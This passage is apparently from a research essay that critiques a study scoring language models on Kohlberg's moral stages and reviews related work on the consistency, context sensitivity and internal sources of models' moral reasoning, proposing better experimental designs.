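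This gives a single value for the whole group of models, and it doesn't measure whether a model stays at the same stage. Suppose one model is at Stages 3, 4 and 5 on three dilemmas, and another is at Stages 4, 5 and 6. Both change stage every time, but the correlation is a perfect 1 because the second is always one stage higher. If the models are instead at Stages 5, 5 and 6 and Stages 5, 6 and 5, both are much more consistent, but the correlation isn't positive because their averages are identical.

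The separate values may have been calculated in another way, but the paper doesn't explain how. A chart caption also describes DeepSeek V3.1's value as notably low. The figure of 0.90 is therefore poor evidence of consistency.

The averages for each dilemma are better evidence, since they differ by only a third of a stage. But only the two Qwen models at the extremes received the same stage for every answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, averaged 5.50, so its answers can't all have been at one stage.

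The models' high scores also account for some of their consistency. If all of a model's answers are at Stages 5 and 6, their standard deviation can hardly exceed 0.5, while the paper reports about 0.75 for humans. Scores would have more room to vary on dilemmas that people usually discuss in terms of loyalty or law.

### Whether the argument fits the choice

Kasat and colleagues also recorded whether each model chose to break the rule at stake, for example by stealing the drug. Across all the models, stated reasons and choices were fairly strongly associated (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1). But GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B often gave Stage 5 or 6 arguments for choices the researchers assigned to Stage 3 or 4. The mismatch was smallest in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking.

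The problem with this analysis is that Kohlberg's theory assigns stages to reasons rather than choices. Nearly all the models followed the rule in the doctor's dilemma. If the rule is to tell the truth, a model can defend it by citing the patient's right to know, which is a valid Stage 5 reason. The paper treats rule-breaking as the principled choice, so it could count that answer as a mismatch.

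Arguing that life matters more than property and then deciding to let the wife die would be a real mismatch. To find such cases, a reader would have to judge whether each argument supports its accompanying choice, without knowing the argument's stage.

### Other studies of moral stages

Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025), in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, asked models from eight developers to estimate how much of their own moral reasoning belongs to each stage. The models mostly placed themselves at Stages 5 and 6 and people lower. This agrees with the judges' scores, but Neuman and colleagues treat it as evidence of how models describe themselves, not of how they reason.

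All eight models said that Heinz should steal the drug. Seven would pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people to one, and the eighth declined to choose. When saving the five meant pushing someone off a footbridge, six refused, one still declined to choose, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro would push. The models' reasons therefore depend on the case to some extent. Neuman and colleagues caution that models may give well-rehearsed answers to famous dilemmas. Textbooks explain which answers to the Heinz dilemma belong to which stage, so models may well have learned from examples of high-scoring answers.

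Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EMNLP*, found much less uniformity. They wrote 88 dilemmas for teachers, which are less likely to appear in training text, and asked 14 models to answer in the role of a teacher. Nine human experts voted on whether each answer was preconventional (scored 1), conventional (2) or postconventional (3).

| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.97 | 2.92 |
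| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.00 | 2.93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.99 | 2.88 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.74 | 2.72 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.99 | 2.84 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.75 | 2.64 |

If these scores are right, some models argue at a conventional level in English and at a mostly postconventional level in Chinese. A stage that is a structured whole shouldn't change with the language. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 5.33 on the six classical dilemmas, so the teacher role or the unfamiliar problems may also have lowered its level here.

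However, five models score about 2.00 in English, while the other nine score 2.53 or higher. Model size doesn't explain the gap, because Qwen2.5-32B is in the higher group while a smaller and a larger version are in the lower one. Another model has identical scores in both languages in every category, which suggests a copying error. The study shows that human raters don't always place models at the top, but its comparison of languages needs repeating.

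### What the same stage on every dilemma would mean

The models' arguments stayed at nearly the same stage across dilemmas, but their choices changed. Most models broke the rule in the trolley, stolen food and promise cases, and kept it in the doctor's case. Kasat and colleagues argue that a system that gives identical outputs to different problems isn't reasoning about them. But these outputs weren't identical, and a system can reason about different problems using the same method, as a clerk does when he carries digits in every sum and gets different totals.

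A model that argues at the same stage across dilemmas while its choices vary fits Kohlberg's own standard for a structured whole. People's stages varied across dilemmas, which was a problem for his theory and a reason to prefer schemas to fixed stages. Kasat and colleagues say they use the theory only as a source of human norms for comparison. That is reasonable, but a departure from those norms shows only that models differ from people, not that they aren't reasoning.

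Their conclusion could still be right. A model that had learned to mention rights and dignity in every dilemma would also argue at Stage 5 or 6 every time. Finding the same stage across dilemmas therefore doesn't distinguish a stable form of deliberation from a learned style of speech.

The lack of progress from lower to higher stages also doesn't show whether models' moral arguments follow fixed stages, because Kohlberg's order applies to one person growing up, and Kasat and colleagues compared fully trained models of different sizes.

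The evidence that alignment training is responsible is also weak. The researchers included no base models. Their partial control was Qwen3-30B Coder, a model trained for coding, which they say had a lower average stage, but its average of 5.33 in their results is higher than those of Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that seven base models already distinguished care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity internally, and that later training reorganised these distinctions without creating them. Because these are subjects of moral concern and not forms of argument, the study does not show when models learn to argue at Stages 5 and 6.

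### Changing the facts of a dilemma

Researchers could learn more by changing a dilemma slightly. Neuman and colleagues suggest versions of the Heinz case in which the drug is less likely to work, or the theft harms other patients. If a model were applying a principle about saving lives, its argument should change when stealing the drug might lead to another patient's death. A model that had only learned a style of argument might still repeat that life matters more than property. Morally irrelevant changes, such as a different colour for the druggist's coat, should not affect the argument or the choice.

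Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models with relevant changes of this kind. They spelled out the benefits of breaking a rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with family. Most of the changes made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. People in a small survey shifted in the same direction, but they shifted most when family replaced strangers, while most models responded more to the stated benefits.

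Models' choices are evidently not fixed, but Sauter and Schirmer didn't analyse the models' arguments. Analysing them would be especially useful for the family cases. If a model appeals to universal principles but breaks the rule more readily for relatives, it is hard to believe that those principles guide its choices, unless it also gives a reason for treating relatives differently.

Kilov and colleagues asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases, then added irrelevant stories, details or chat histories. The number of features the models listed changed, but the features stayed similar in meaning by an automatic measure. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), by contrast, reports that emotional but irrelevant text can shift models' moral judgements by over 30%.

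These results are compatible, because a model could list the same considerations each time but weigh them differently. An irrelevant detail could then change its choice without changing its stated reasons. A stable list is also weak evidence by itself, since a model that mentioned harm and fairness in every case would produce one too. A convincing study would make both relevant and irrelevant changes to the same dilemmas, and record the model's argument and choice each time.

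Researchers could also intervene inside the model, since a written argument may not reflect the computation behind a choice. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) uses pairs such as "Lying to save innocent lives" and "Lying to save your public face" to find attention heads whose activity, when copied between prompts, shifts the model's moral answer. The paper cautions that its estimates from these pairs are inflated, because the same pairs were used to choose the heads. A useful next step would be to copy this activity before a model writes its argument. If the choice changed but the argument still supported the old one, the choice and the argument would have separate sources.

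### Looking for an order during training

To test Kohlberg's claim of a fixed order, researchers would have to follow individual models through training. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) did something similar for simpler moral distinctions, using 37 saved versions of the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo-2 from early in its training. After about 1,000 training steps, probes could distinguish sentences with a morally loaded word, such as "betrayed", from sentences with a neutral one, such as "greeted". They could distinguish sentences whose moral meaning depends on context, such as lying to protect a brother and lying to humiliate him, only after about 5,000 steps.

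This order of learning is not a sequence of Kohlberg's stages. Reblitz-Richardson also warns that the timing depends on how easily the answer can be predicted from individual words. To show that the model represented more than particular words, he tested probes on types of sentence they hadn't been trained on.

A study of Kohlberg's stages would face the same problem with vocabulary. Words such as "punish" are probably more common in ordinary text than "social contract", so a model might learn to write Stage 1 arguments before Stage 5 ones only because it learns common words first. Researchers would need to write the arguments for each stage in equally common words. They could then check throughout training which arguments the model gave the highest probability after a dilemma. If models trained on different text went through the stages in the same order, that would be much better evidence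 for Kohlberg's sequence than the high scores of finished models.
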